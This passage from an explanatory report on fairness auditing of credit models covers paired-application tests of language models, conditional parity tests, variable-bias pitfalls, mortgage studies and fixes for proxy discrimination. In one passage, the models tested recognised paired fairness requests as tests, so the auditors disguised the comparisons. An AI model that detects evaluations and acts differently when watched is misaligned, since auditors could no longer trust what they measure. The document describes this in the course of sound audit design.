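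If both methods use a simple linear classifier, Fang and colleagues' matching is the exact reverse of the corrected distance that Yurochkin, Bower and Sun proposed. Fang and colleagues match firms only on the combination of characteristics that predicts group membership. The corrected distance ignores that combination and compares people on everything else, so two applicants could match perfectly under one method and be far apart under the other.

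### Paired applications to language models

An auditor can avoid choosing scales and weights by creating a pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or stated race, instead of looking for a similar pair among real applicants. The distance between the two applications is zero, so any difference in treatment is a violation. Researchers have used such pairs to test large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, as loan underwriters.

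*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, each in six versions that combined two races with three credit scores. Each model recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and an interest rate 0.35 points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the gaps were 13.3 and 0.47 points. All eight models tested recommended higher rates for Black applicants, but they were models available in April 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

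Lenders would rarely write an applicant's race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried signalling it with names. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. When they used cities with large or small Black populations instead, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. When race was stated, telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap to 0.14 points.

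*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also compared simulated mortgage applicants who differed only in stated race, using models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Differences in interest rates were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial details, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. An auditor who uses a prompt with few details may therefore overestimate the bias in decisions on complete applications.

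Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found a much smaller difference in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with white names. That many pairs would very probably have been enough to detect a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found for names. But the two experiments used different models and applications, so they can't establish that language models in general have improved.

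The average also hides some unequal treatment. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs, the model approved one applicant and refused the other. It approved the applicant with the white name in 12 of those pairs and the applicant with the Black name in 10, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Those figures show no sign of racial bias, but all 22 pairs violate individual fairness, because a name should not decide whether someone gets a mortgage.

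Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For lending, the results rule out a rating gap as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but not a similarly small ranking penalty.

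The experiment also exposed a problem with ranking otherwise identical applications side by side. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models always ranked them equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards about the purpose of requests like these, the models usually identified them as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison by also varying the quality of the applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. In these disguised sets, the models ranked applicants listed first 0.11 places higher on average. An applicant's place in the list is surely not an essential attribute, so this is another kind of individual unfairness that a comparison of racial groups would miss.

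When auditors compare the gap between groups with random variation, they also need to calculate both from the same number of results. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit that divides the gap between the best- and worst-treated of six groups by the difference between two repeat runs. Even if the model treats all the groups alike, the result will be about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random results are usually further apart than two random results. An auditor who expected a fair model to score 1 would wrongly report bias.

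Comparing only final decisions can hide unequal treatment at earlier stages. In 24,000 simulated credit cases, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) found that signs of a prestigious education affected applicants' scores even though approval rates differed little. The difference in scores could matter to an applicant if the lender later used the score to set the price of the loan.

### Objections to judging fairness by similarity

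Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness because somebody has to make moral judgements before anyone can apply it. To compare P and Q, for example, the analyst must first choose the attributes, and that choice settles the important question of whether Q's postcode may count against her. Supporters can reply that the calculation still requires the lender to state its judgement and apply it to everyone. A lender that ignores the postcode when comparing two white applicants can't bring it back to explain why a Black applicant did worse. Supporters who make this reply defend individual fairness well as a method of auditing, but they concede that it can't define fairness on its own.

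Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always combine the things that matter. It isn't obvious how many months of steady employment should offset a missed payment. An analyst can avoid some of these trade-offs by comparing only people who are close on every attribute separately. If the limit were 0.25 standard deviations, for instance, the analyst would not compare P and Q, because their debt ratios are 0.3 apart. This removes the need for weights but leaves fewer pairs to test.

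He also worries that a distance learned from people's judgements may absorb their prejudices. A lender can partly check for this by showing reviewers the same pair of files with different names and seeing whether their similarity ratings change. But changing the names won't reveal a prejudice that reviewers may share about districts or occupations.

A more practical difficulty is that the test can give unusual applicants almost no protection. If a recent immigrant with a foreign employer and no credit history is 3 units from her nearest neighbour, the test allows their chances of approval to differ by 60 percentage points. The 712 micro-firms that Fang and colleagues' audit left out may have had a similar problem. The lender should report how many applicants in each protected group have close neighbours, and have someone review those who don't by hand. It can also invent a near neighbour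 by slightly changing an applicant's file, for example by adding $500 to her income, and check that the score doesn't jump. This can reveal an erratic model, but not one that is consistently unfair to people like her.

A lender can also treat similar applicants alike but treat them all badly, for example by charging everyone 40 percent interest. Fleisher uses counterexamples to argue that treating similar people alike is not enough for fairness. Competition may discourage such high rates, but applicants with few other options can't rely on it. The lender therefore has to justify the level of its prices separately, by comparing them with its costs and losses.

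Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness need not rest on conflicting principles. Someone who thinks past segregation makes it unfair to judge people by district can leave district out of the distance, which would protect Q and probably narrow the gap between racial groups. The two kinds of fairness can still conflict in practice. If two groups differ in income and the lender accepts income as essential, treating similar applicants alike will still produce unequal approval rates.

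He also contrasts individual fairness with individual justice, the legal idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. Suppose two applicants have identical files, each showing three missed payments, but one applicant missed hers while she was in hospital. A loan officer who listens to her explanation and approves only her loan violates individual fairness if similarity is measured from the files alone. The Finnish tribunal's demand for an individual assessment in the Svea Ekonomi case reflects a similar concern.

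A lender can partly reconcile the two by recording the hospital stay and making the same allowance for anyone who can document one. It can't list every good excuse in advance, so loan officers will still need some discretion, and the lender should check whether they use it consistently. If they accept medical explanations from 60 percent of the white applicants who offer them and 30 percent of the Black applicants with equally good evidence, their discretion has become another source of unequal treatment.

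## Checking the results across groups without controlling for too much or too little

A lender can pass every comparison between two applicants and still treat one group worse than another. Suppose an analyst matches 1,000 minority applicants with 1,000 majority applicants, and the people in each pair are similar enough that the fairness rule allows their chances of approval to differ by up to 8 percentage points. In every pair, the minority applicant's chance is 5 points lower. No pair breaks the rule, but the minority group gets about 50 fewer loans. The tolerance is meant for small accidental differences, but here every difference favors the majority applicant. The analyst therefore also has to compare approval rates or prices for comparable applicants across groups.

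### Equal approval rates within a class

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, call this requirement conditional statistical parity. It holds if

P(approved | protected group, X_c) = P(approved | other group, X_c)

Here X_c is the set of characteristics the analyst holds fixed, such as income, time in the current job and credit history. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, this is ordinary statistical parity.

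The result depends on which characteristics are in X_c. In the earlier example with 400 applicants, the lender fails if X_c is the record of late payments, because minority applicants' approval rate was 10 points lower among people with the same record, but passes if X_c is district, because the rates were equal within each district. The characteristics held fixed should therefore be the essential attributes, and the analyst should choose them before seeing any gaps. If people disagree about whether district is essential, the analyst can report the gap both with and without holding district fixed. The difference between the two figures is the part of the gap that the lender can justify only if its use of district is justified.

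Small gaps can arise by chance, so Hurlin and colleagues add a significance test. Within each class, the analyst works out how many people from each group the lender would have approved and refused if group made no difference. The analyst then squares the difference between each actual and expected number, divides by the expected number and adds up the results across all the classes. For the late-payment classes the total is about 6.5, and chance alone would produce a total that large only about 4 percent of the time. The 10-point gap among people with late payments could easily be luck if taken alone, since chance would produce a gap that size about a quarter of the time. Adding the classes together can reveal a pattern that a class-by-class review would miss.

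An analyst can also use a clustering algorithm to sort applicants into classes with similar files. Hurlin and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody has to pick the important characteristics beforehand, but somebody still decides which characteristics the algorithm receives. If district is one of them, the classes may largely match the districts.

They tried the test on the German Credit data, using two classes from a clustering algorithm and six kinds of model that did not use sex. Most of the models passed, but a neural network failed. They then rebuilt a decision tree that had passed, changing only the range of settings that the software searched. The new tree was slightly less accurate, at 79 percent instead of 81.5, and failed almost every fairness test they applied. A lender should therefore repeat the group comparison whenever it retrains a model, even if the inputs stay the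 same. The experiment is weaker evidence about discrimination against women, because the dataset's coding of sex is faulty and they used the same 1,000 borrowers to build and test the models.

Equal treatment within a class can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving record, so an insurer that charges both the same price overcharges the women.

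### The diploma and the district

An analyst who controls for too few variables risks omitted-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes loan officers who consider payment history when the analyst's data don't record it. If payment history differs between racial groups, comparing loan decisions across those groups can suggest discrimination where there is none.

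Controlling for too much causes the opposite problem, included-variable bias. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well and held the rule unlawful whatever the company's motive. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes a passage from the opinion condemning tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

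The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, imagines testing the company's decisions with a regression that controls for education. The regression would compare Black and white workers who both had diplomas or both lacked them, so it would probably find a smaller racial gap. The smaller gap would not be a defence, because the complaint was about the diploma rule itself.

The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and everyone has a 5 percent risk of default. The lender refuses every application from one district and approves all the others. In the first group 80 people live in the refused district, and in the second group 20 do, so the lender approves 20 people from the first group and 80 from the second. The middle column of the table shows the gap in approval rates. The last column shows the gap if residents of the refused district instead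 have a 30 percent risk of default.

| What the analyst holds fixed | Gap if everyone's risk is 5 percent | Gap if the refused district's risk is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 points | 60 points |
| District | 0 points | 0 points |
| Risk of default | 60 points | 0 points |

In the middle column the lender is redlining, and in the last it is avoiding loans that would probably lose money. Both lenders have a raw gap of 60 points and no gap after controlling for district, so neither measure distinguishes them, but the gap after controlling for risk does.

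Comparing only people with exactly the same risk can still hide a gap. Suppose residents of the refused district had a 6 percent risk and everyone else 5 percent. The analyst would again find no gap, because the lender refused everyone at 6 percent and approved everyone at 5. Few lenders could justify refusing a whole district over one percentage point of risk, so the analyst should compare people within a band of risk that a lender would ordinarily treat as the same.

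### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues turn this idea into a method called risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps.

In the first, the analyst takes past loans with known outcomes and uses everything on file to estimate each applicant's risk of default. This includes district, which can affect the estimate only as far as it helps predict default. It also includes race and sex, because leaving them out can make the estimates wrong. In criminal justice, for example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that leaves out sex overstates women's risk of reoffending. A lender could not lawfully use such a model to decide on loans, but the analyst uses it only to check decisions the lender has already made.

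In the second step, the analyst fits a regression that explains the lender's decisions by estimated risk and group membership, and nothing else:

log-odds of approval = g(risk) + θ × (1 if the applicant is in the protected group)

The function g describes how approval changes with risk, and θ is the remaining difference between the groups. Suppose that, among applicants with a 5 percent risk, the lender approves 90 percent of the majority and 80 percent of the minority. The odds of approval are then 9 to 1 for the majority and 4 to 1 for the minority, so the minority's odds are 4/9 of the majority's. If this ratio is the same at other levels of risk, θ is the natural logarithm of 4/9, or about −0.81.

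The third step deals with information that the decision-maker had and the analyst doesn't. For example, a loan officer may have seen a letter offering an applicant a better job. Approved applicants would then tend to be safer than refused applicants with identical files. Since the risk estimates come from approved loans, they would be too low for refused applicants. The analyst assumes a hidden yes-or-no factor like this letter, limits how strongly it can affect both the decision and the outcome, and lets it be more common in one group than in the other. Repeating the calculation for many such factors gives a smallest and a largest plausible gap.

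Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they suspect has a weapon, and the records show whether they found one. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Controlling instead for only the estimated risk of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2.

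The ratio fell with the full set of controls partly because they included reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. It rose when risk was the only control because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed, at 2.7 percent compared with 1.5 percent of Black people and 1.7 percent of Hispanic people. The gaps remained even after allowing for a hidden factor that could triple the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon.

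A single average can still hide differences between groups that vary with risk. At low levels of risk, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, and at high levels they did the reverse. A lender could likewise favour one group among its safest applicants and another among its riskiest, and the two differences could cancel out in θ. Plotting the approval rate against risk for each group would show this.

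### When the measured risk is wrong

In the district example, an analyst could not complete the first step using the lender's own records, because the lender refused everyone in the district and so has no repayment outcomes from there. An analyst who used a model trained on borrowers from elsewhere would have to assume that district residents repay at the same rate as those borrowers with similar finances. Jung and colleagues' method requires some approved loans among people whose files resemble those of the refused applicants.

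Suppose the analyst buys repayment records from other lenders and finds that 15 percent of borrowers in the district defaulted. The only lenders willing to operate there charge very high interest, and so many borrowers fell behind because their instalments were large. At an ordinary rate, only 5 percent would have defaulted. If the analyst uses the 15 percent figure, they will conclude that the lender refused people because they were riskier, and the 60-point gap will disappear.

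The third step might not catch this, because it tests for information missing from the file and assumes that the outcome is right. Measuring risk by early missed payments would also make worse treatment of the seasonal workers look justified, since they pay late but repay in the end. The analyst should repeat the comparison with a second outcome, such as losses by the end of the loan, and be suspicious if the gap changes a lot.

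### The Boston mortgage study

The choice of controls was the main issue in the best-known American study of mortgage discrimination. In 1990, lenders in the Boston area refused about 30 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11 percent of white applicants. The Boston Fed (2020) recounts that lenders objected on the grounds of omitted variables, saying these figures proved nothing because the published data left out credit histories, debts and the size of each loan relative to the value of the home.

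Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston responded by collecting the missing information. They asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about each applicant, and their final sample had more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and 2,300 white ones. Munnell, Browne and colleagues reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that controlling for the new information reduced the ratio of minority to white refusal rates from 2.7 to 1 to roughly 1.6 to 1. Minority applicants with the white applicants' characteristics would have had a 17 percent chance of refusal, compared with 11 percent for the white applicants. The controls therefore accounted for about 13 points of the original 19-percentage-point gap.

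Critics argued that the study still omitted relevant variables, contained data errors and ignored how borrowers and lenders negotiate. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied in 1995 that most of the allegedly missing variables were in its appendix or closely matched variables already in the model. They also found that correcting the real errors did not change the result. They were defending their own work, but the bank had released the data in 1993, so critics could run their own regressions.

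The most persistent objection involved no controls. It held that if lenders set a higher standard for minority applicants, the minority borrowers they accepted should default less often than white borrowers. Foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's white and minority neighbourhoods, so some critics concluded that there was no discrimination. The economist Gary Becker supported this argument.

Comparing average default rates can miss a double standard. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 5 percent, but minority applicants only up to 3 percent. Half of its white borrowers have a 1 percent risk and half have a 5 percent risk, while all its minority borrowers have a 3 percent risk. Both groups default at a rate of 3 percent, although the lender refuses minority applicants it would have accepted had they been white. The double standard affects the applicants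 closest to the cutoff, and a group's average default rate is a poor guide to their risk.

The error can also go the other way. Jung and colleagues describe a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. If its good white applicants repay 95 percent of the time and its good Black applicants 99 percent, the default rates will make it look as if the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, though it doesn't. The Boston figures were also flawed because they recorded foreclosures by neighbourhood, not by the borrower's race, and more than half of the minority applicants in the study planned to buy in mostly white areas.

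Browne and Tootell also explain that comparing individual files would have missed the pattern, because most applicants, white or not, had some flaw that a lender could cite as a reason for refusal. By their estimate, lenders refused fewer than 10 percent of minority applicants because of race. Any single refusal might have been bad luck, so the difference became visible only across thousands of applications.

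### Mortgage decisions in 2018 and 2019

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) repeated the exercise with nearly 9 million applications from across the United States. By then, most lenders ran applications through automated underwriting software from government-backed mortgage institutions. The software recommends for or against a loan without using race or neighbourhood, but the lender makes the final decision. The table shows how much more often lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in percentage points.

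| What the comparison holds fixed | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Also credit score, debts, income, loan size, home equity, lender, county and month | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For comparison, Bhutta and colleagues put the unexplained gap in the published version of the Boston study at about 8 points. Because both studies had detailed information about applicants, Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better compliance with fair lending laws. Other recent studies found gaps of 7 to 10 points for mortgages, but they did not control for credit scores.

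Even the last 2 points may not be discrimination. With the same applicant characteristics held fixed, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants. The software had no access to race, so this gap must have been due to something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues then ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strictly they treated white applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps and the most lenient had almost none, as one would expect if strict lenders were applying tougher standards to those missing characteristics. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than the loans' recorded characteristics predicted.

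Discrimination could also explain why strict lenders have the largest gaps. Suppose every lender makes a minority applicant's chance of refusal a fifth higher than it should be. A lender that refuses 5 percent of white applicants would then have a gap of 1 point, and one that refuses 20 percent would have a gap of 4 points. The software's own 1.5-point gap is stronger evidence than the ranking that the data omitted something relevant.

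The study tests only whether lenders treated applicants differently because of race. Its controls suit that question but would be too many for a study of disparate impact. Holding the lender fixed removes any gap that arises because minority applicants tend to use stricter lenders, and holding credit scores fixed removes any that arises because credit files measure some groups less accurately. Bhutta and colleagues say that they did not examine errors in credit records or whether lenders' extra requirements were justified, and they suggest that some of those requirements may have an unjustified effect on minority applicants.

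### Profits on online loans

Controls are even less helpful when a model makes the whole decision. If a model sets interest rates without using race, a regression that correctly controls for every input will find no racial gap, however badly the model treats one group, because the inputs already fully explain the rates. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the profits that an American online lending platform made on different groups in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*.

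They reason that a lender which prices each loan according to its risk should earn about the same return from every group. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for the risk they posed. Comparing returns partly avoids the problem with default rates, because a riskier borrower should pay a higher interest rate to make up for the extra losses. The audit covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019.

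| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3 to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Judging by the returns, the platform seems to have charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. A comparison of interest rates alone would suggest instead that it treated Black borrowers worse than white borrowers, and men and women about the same.

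Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the low returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, but it sought some of the highest returns from these groups, which makes their low returns harder to explain. These groups might also have been better at rejecting expensive offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers used later applications to estimate the returns if everyone had accepted the first offer.

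The more likely cause was miscalibration, meaning that the predicted risk did not match the actual default rate. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built their own from the same inputs. Their model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. The platform's prices followed the same pattern, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. As in the car insurance example, the files did not contain whatever made women safer than men with similar finances, so women paid for a risk they did not pose.

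Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors but barely improved how well it ranked borrowers by risk (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). Approval rates would have risen by 1.5 points for women and fallen by about 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. American lenders can't lawfully use such a model. It would also breach individual fairness, since a Black and a white applicant with identical files would pay different interest rates.

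Coots and colleagues argued that the uncorrected gaps could count as disparate impact under ECOA, so a lender could be liable whether or not it corrected them. They wrote before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, so under the current rule only the correction would be unlawful. They suggested looking for new information that would explain the differences, but admitted that it wasn't clear what that information would be. One possibility is help from family and friends, which can prevent a default but doesn't appear in a credit file.

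The test covers only prices, so it would miss a platform that refused Black applicants at random but charged the rest fairly, because that platform would earn normal returns on the loans it made. It would detect a lender that charged more to people who don't compare offers, if those people belonged mostly to one group. American courts have rejected such "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms.

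### What imputed race does to a regression

Like most American audits outside mortgage lending, this one relied on imputed group membership, in this case race estimated from names and addresses and sex estimated from first names. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that when an auditor sorts people by estimated race, each group's result becomes a mixture of the results for everyone the method has put there. With only two groups, and errors unrelated to the outcome, the relationship is simple:

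measured gap = true gap × (minority share of those labelled minority − minority share of those labelled majority)

Suppose the true gap in approval rates between the majority and the minority is 20 points. If 74 percent of the people labelled minority and 11 percent of those labelled majority belong to the minority, the measured gap is 20 × (0.74 − 0.11), or 12.6 points. The labelling errors hide more than a third of the gap, although the labels are mostly right.

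Those percentages come from the paper's data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people report their race when they register. Xin and colleagues estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and ZIP code. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74 percent had reported that they were Black. But it labelled almost a third of all Black voters as white, so an auditor who looked only at the 74 percent figure would overestimate how well the method works.

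The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race and then compared people by estimated race, the gap fell to $1.71, solely because the estimated groups mixed people of different reported races. But when they used the premiums they had first assigned, the gap by estimated race was $3.42, larger than the gap by reported race.

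The gap grew because the method relies partly on addresses, so its labels are more closely tied to ZIP codes than race is. A price that depends on ZIP code will appear to depend more on race than it does. This distortion remained after controlling for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code, when the gap was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. These car insurance data are an extreme case because premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex. For a loan that depends mainly on income and credit history, mixing might matter more, and the estimated gap could be too small.

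The true difference in the platform's returns on Black and white borrowers could therefore be larger or smaller than the audit found. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that using estimated race hides much of a real disparity, but the premiums show that it can also exaggerate one. The result for women is less vulnerable to this problem, because first names do not depend on address in the same way.

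If an auditor compared only people in the same ZIP code to remove the distortion, that would hide redlining, for the same reason that controlling for district hid it in the example of the two groups of 100. It would be better to check the estimates against a sample of borrowers who have reported their race. Xin and colleagues also point to a UK government proposal for trusted third parties, which could hold people's reported race and run the comparison without sharing that data with the company.

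## Changing the model when a characteristic fails

When a characteristic fails, lenders usually try the model without it. Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed named this "drop-one" analysis as their main repair. The lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups narrows without much loss of accuracy. One former regulator said companies seldom go further.

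### Removing the characteristic

Removing a characteristic has little effect when another input carries nearly the same information. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who live in the south of a city. The model also includes the branch they use, but gives it no weight. Of the people who use a southern branch, 95 percent live in the south, compared with 5 percent of those who use a northern one. If the lender deletes the district and retrains, the model will deduct about 18 points for using a southern branch, and most applicants' scores will hardly change. Deleting the branch and keeping the district changes no scores. Drop-one analysis, which deletes one input at a time, therefore suggests that neither input is responsible for the score gap between south and north, when the lender would have to delete both to remove it.

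Tschantz describes the general problem. If race helps predict default and the model isn't given it, training may build a substitute from the remaining inputs.

A lender could try to prevent this by deleting every input that correlates with race. Lam tested how this affects accuracy, using a US survey of mortgage borrowers. One model used all the data. Another left out race and every characteristic whose correlation with being Black was stronger than 0.05 in either direction, which removed 89 of 1,012. The second model was significantly less accurate at predicting which loans would fall at least 60 days behind. However, a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation. Most lenders would delete less, so the experiment probably overstates the usual loss of accuracy.

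Removal works best for a characteristic that adds little to the prediction. After removing one, the lender should test whether the remaining inputs together still reveal an applicant's group.

### Altering the characteristic

Sharma proposes keeping a characteristic but changing its values. In the simplest case, a lender might cap length of credit history at 15 years, so that the longest histories no longer pick out older applicants. The adjuster is a more general version. It uses the rest of an applicant's file to calculate a correction and adds this to the characteristic. The best corrections make the adjusted characteristic reveal as little as possible about the group while changing it as little as possible:

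L(g) = D(x + g(o), Z) + λ × ‖g(o)‖

Here x is the original characteristic, o is the applicant's other data, g(o) is the correction and Z is group membership. D is the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted characteristic, the same quantity that Sharma's detection test uses. The last term measures the size of the corrections, and a smaller λ allows larger ones.

The largest share is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever someone crosses from one region into another. Sharma therefore trains the adjuster on a smooth approximation that counts each person partly in several neighbouring regions. The method requires group membership for training but not for scoring new applicants.

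Sharma tried this on the Californian data in which education had narrowly failed the detection test for the census category "some other race". The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Removing education lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows the results when the adjuster was a small neural network.

| Version of education | Largest group share in any region | AUC gained over removal | Share of the gain kept |
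|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.4% | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 1 | 29.1% | 0.0100 | 98% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 | 51% |

The first setting changed too little to meet the 28 percent threshold, but the other three changed enough. Random noise was a much worse way to hide the group. Adding enough noise to reduce the largest share to 19.5 percent left education no more useful than if Sharma had removed it.

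### Whether the adjuster hides anything from the model

Sharma acknowledges that the adjuster deals with one characteristic at a time, and that several others together may still reveal the group. The problem is larger than this, because the model still has all the data the adjuster used to calculate the correction.

In the earlier phone-plan example, all the branch applicants with prepaid plans belonged to the protected group, and none of those with monthly plans did. Suppose one of the prepaid applicants has a credit history of four years and one of the monthly applicants has a history of eight. The adjuster adds two years to the first history and subtracts two from the second, so both become six. Credit history alone no longer distinguishes the two applicants, but a model that also uses their phone plans can learn to recover the original values.

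In principle, then, a flexible enough model can undo the correction completely, and the full set of inputs still reveals as much about group membership as before. This may be one reason the model stays so accurate. Sharma's results show how much education reveals on its own and how accurate the model is, but not whether the model's scores depend less on group membership. A lender that uses the adjuster should measure that directly, because the adjuster may have changed the characteristic only enough to pass the test.

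The adjuster also makes decisions harder to explain. Two people with the same schooling can receive different adjusted values, and a lender that must give specific reasons for a refusal can't easily tell an applicant that her "adjusted education" was too low.

### Training with the protected attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects without dropping the disputed characteristics. The lender includes the protected attribute when it trains the model, so that no other input serves as a proxy for it. When it scores applicants, it sets that attribute to the population average for everyone.

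The loan file from the earlier section on revealing characteristics shows how this works with two variables, group membership and school. In that file, 5 percent of the 1,000 majority borrowers and 15 percent of the 1,000 minority borrowers defaulted. The table shows the default risk that different linear models would estimate.

| Model | Other schools | High-default school | Extra risk for the school |
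|---|---|---|---|
| School only | 7.8% | 16.3% | 8.6 points |
| School and group, majority borrower | 4.5% | 9.7% | 5.2 points |
| School and group, minority borrower | 12.8% | 18.0% | 5.2 points |
| School and group, everyone given the average group value | 8.6% | 13.8% | 5.2 points |
| Neither | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |

The first model adds too much risk for attending a high-default school because 80 percent of the borrowers from those schools belong to the minority, compared with 40 percent of the others. Among borrowers from the same kind of school, minority borrowers' risk is 8.4 points higher. Without data on the group, the model attributes 40 percent of that difference, or 3.4 points, to the school. Once the model includes the group, only the school's own 5.2 points remain. The model in the fourth row still adds those 5.2 points but no longer uses anyone's actual group.

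Using the average also keeps the overall estimate at the true default rate of 10 percent. Scoring everyone as white, as Lam does, would lower the estimate to 5.8 percent.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a change in a characteristic's weight as direct evidence that it is acting as a proxy. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers did much the same by comparing a model that included the protected attribute with one that didn't. Such a rule needs to set a minimum change in weight, however, because even late payments lose a little weight in the loan file.

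This repair has two limits. The estimates are wrong for both groups, averaging 10.8 percent for minority borrowers and 9.2 percent for majority borrowers. A lender that priced loans this way would charge minority borrowers too little for their risk and majority borrowers too much, as the online lending platform seems to have done with Black borrowers and women.

The other limit is that minority borrowers who repay are still more likely than others who repay to have attended a high-default school, and the model adds 5.2 points to the estimated risk of each one who did. The repair stops the school from predicting default through race, which would be enough for a lender who objected only to that. But it doesn't make the school an equally good measure of reliability for both groups.

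Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested two methods of this kind on pretrial detention decisions in New York City. Both would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. Prince and Schwarcz list a similar possible remedy for proxy discrimination, which would require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables".

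### Whether a lender may train on race

Lam quotes Regulation B, which prohibits lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". The regulation has exceptions for monitoring, for lenders testing and correcting their own compliance, and for special credit programmes. Lam concludes that it might not allow a lender to train a model on race, even if the finished model ignores each applicant's race.

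Yang and Dobbie argue that such a model respects the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it does not treat anyone differently based on race. Their argument has some force, since changing an applicant's recorded race would not change her score. But that guarantee restricts governments, not private lenders, so the argument supports the method only by analogy. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry generally do not think they can use demographic data to build a model, even to reduce discrimination.

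The 2026 change to Regulation B gives these lenders no more reassurance, because disparate treatment is still unlawful. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A training file with a column for race could look like such evidence. Sharma's adjuster also uses group membership in training, and Sharma says the legality of this is unsettled.

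Age is easier, because American lenders are already allowed to score it under certain conditions. A lender could probably train with age and then neutralise it, as long as the lender checked that applicants aged 62 or over did not lose points.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

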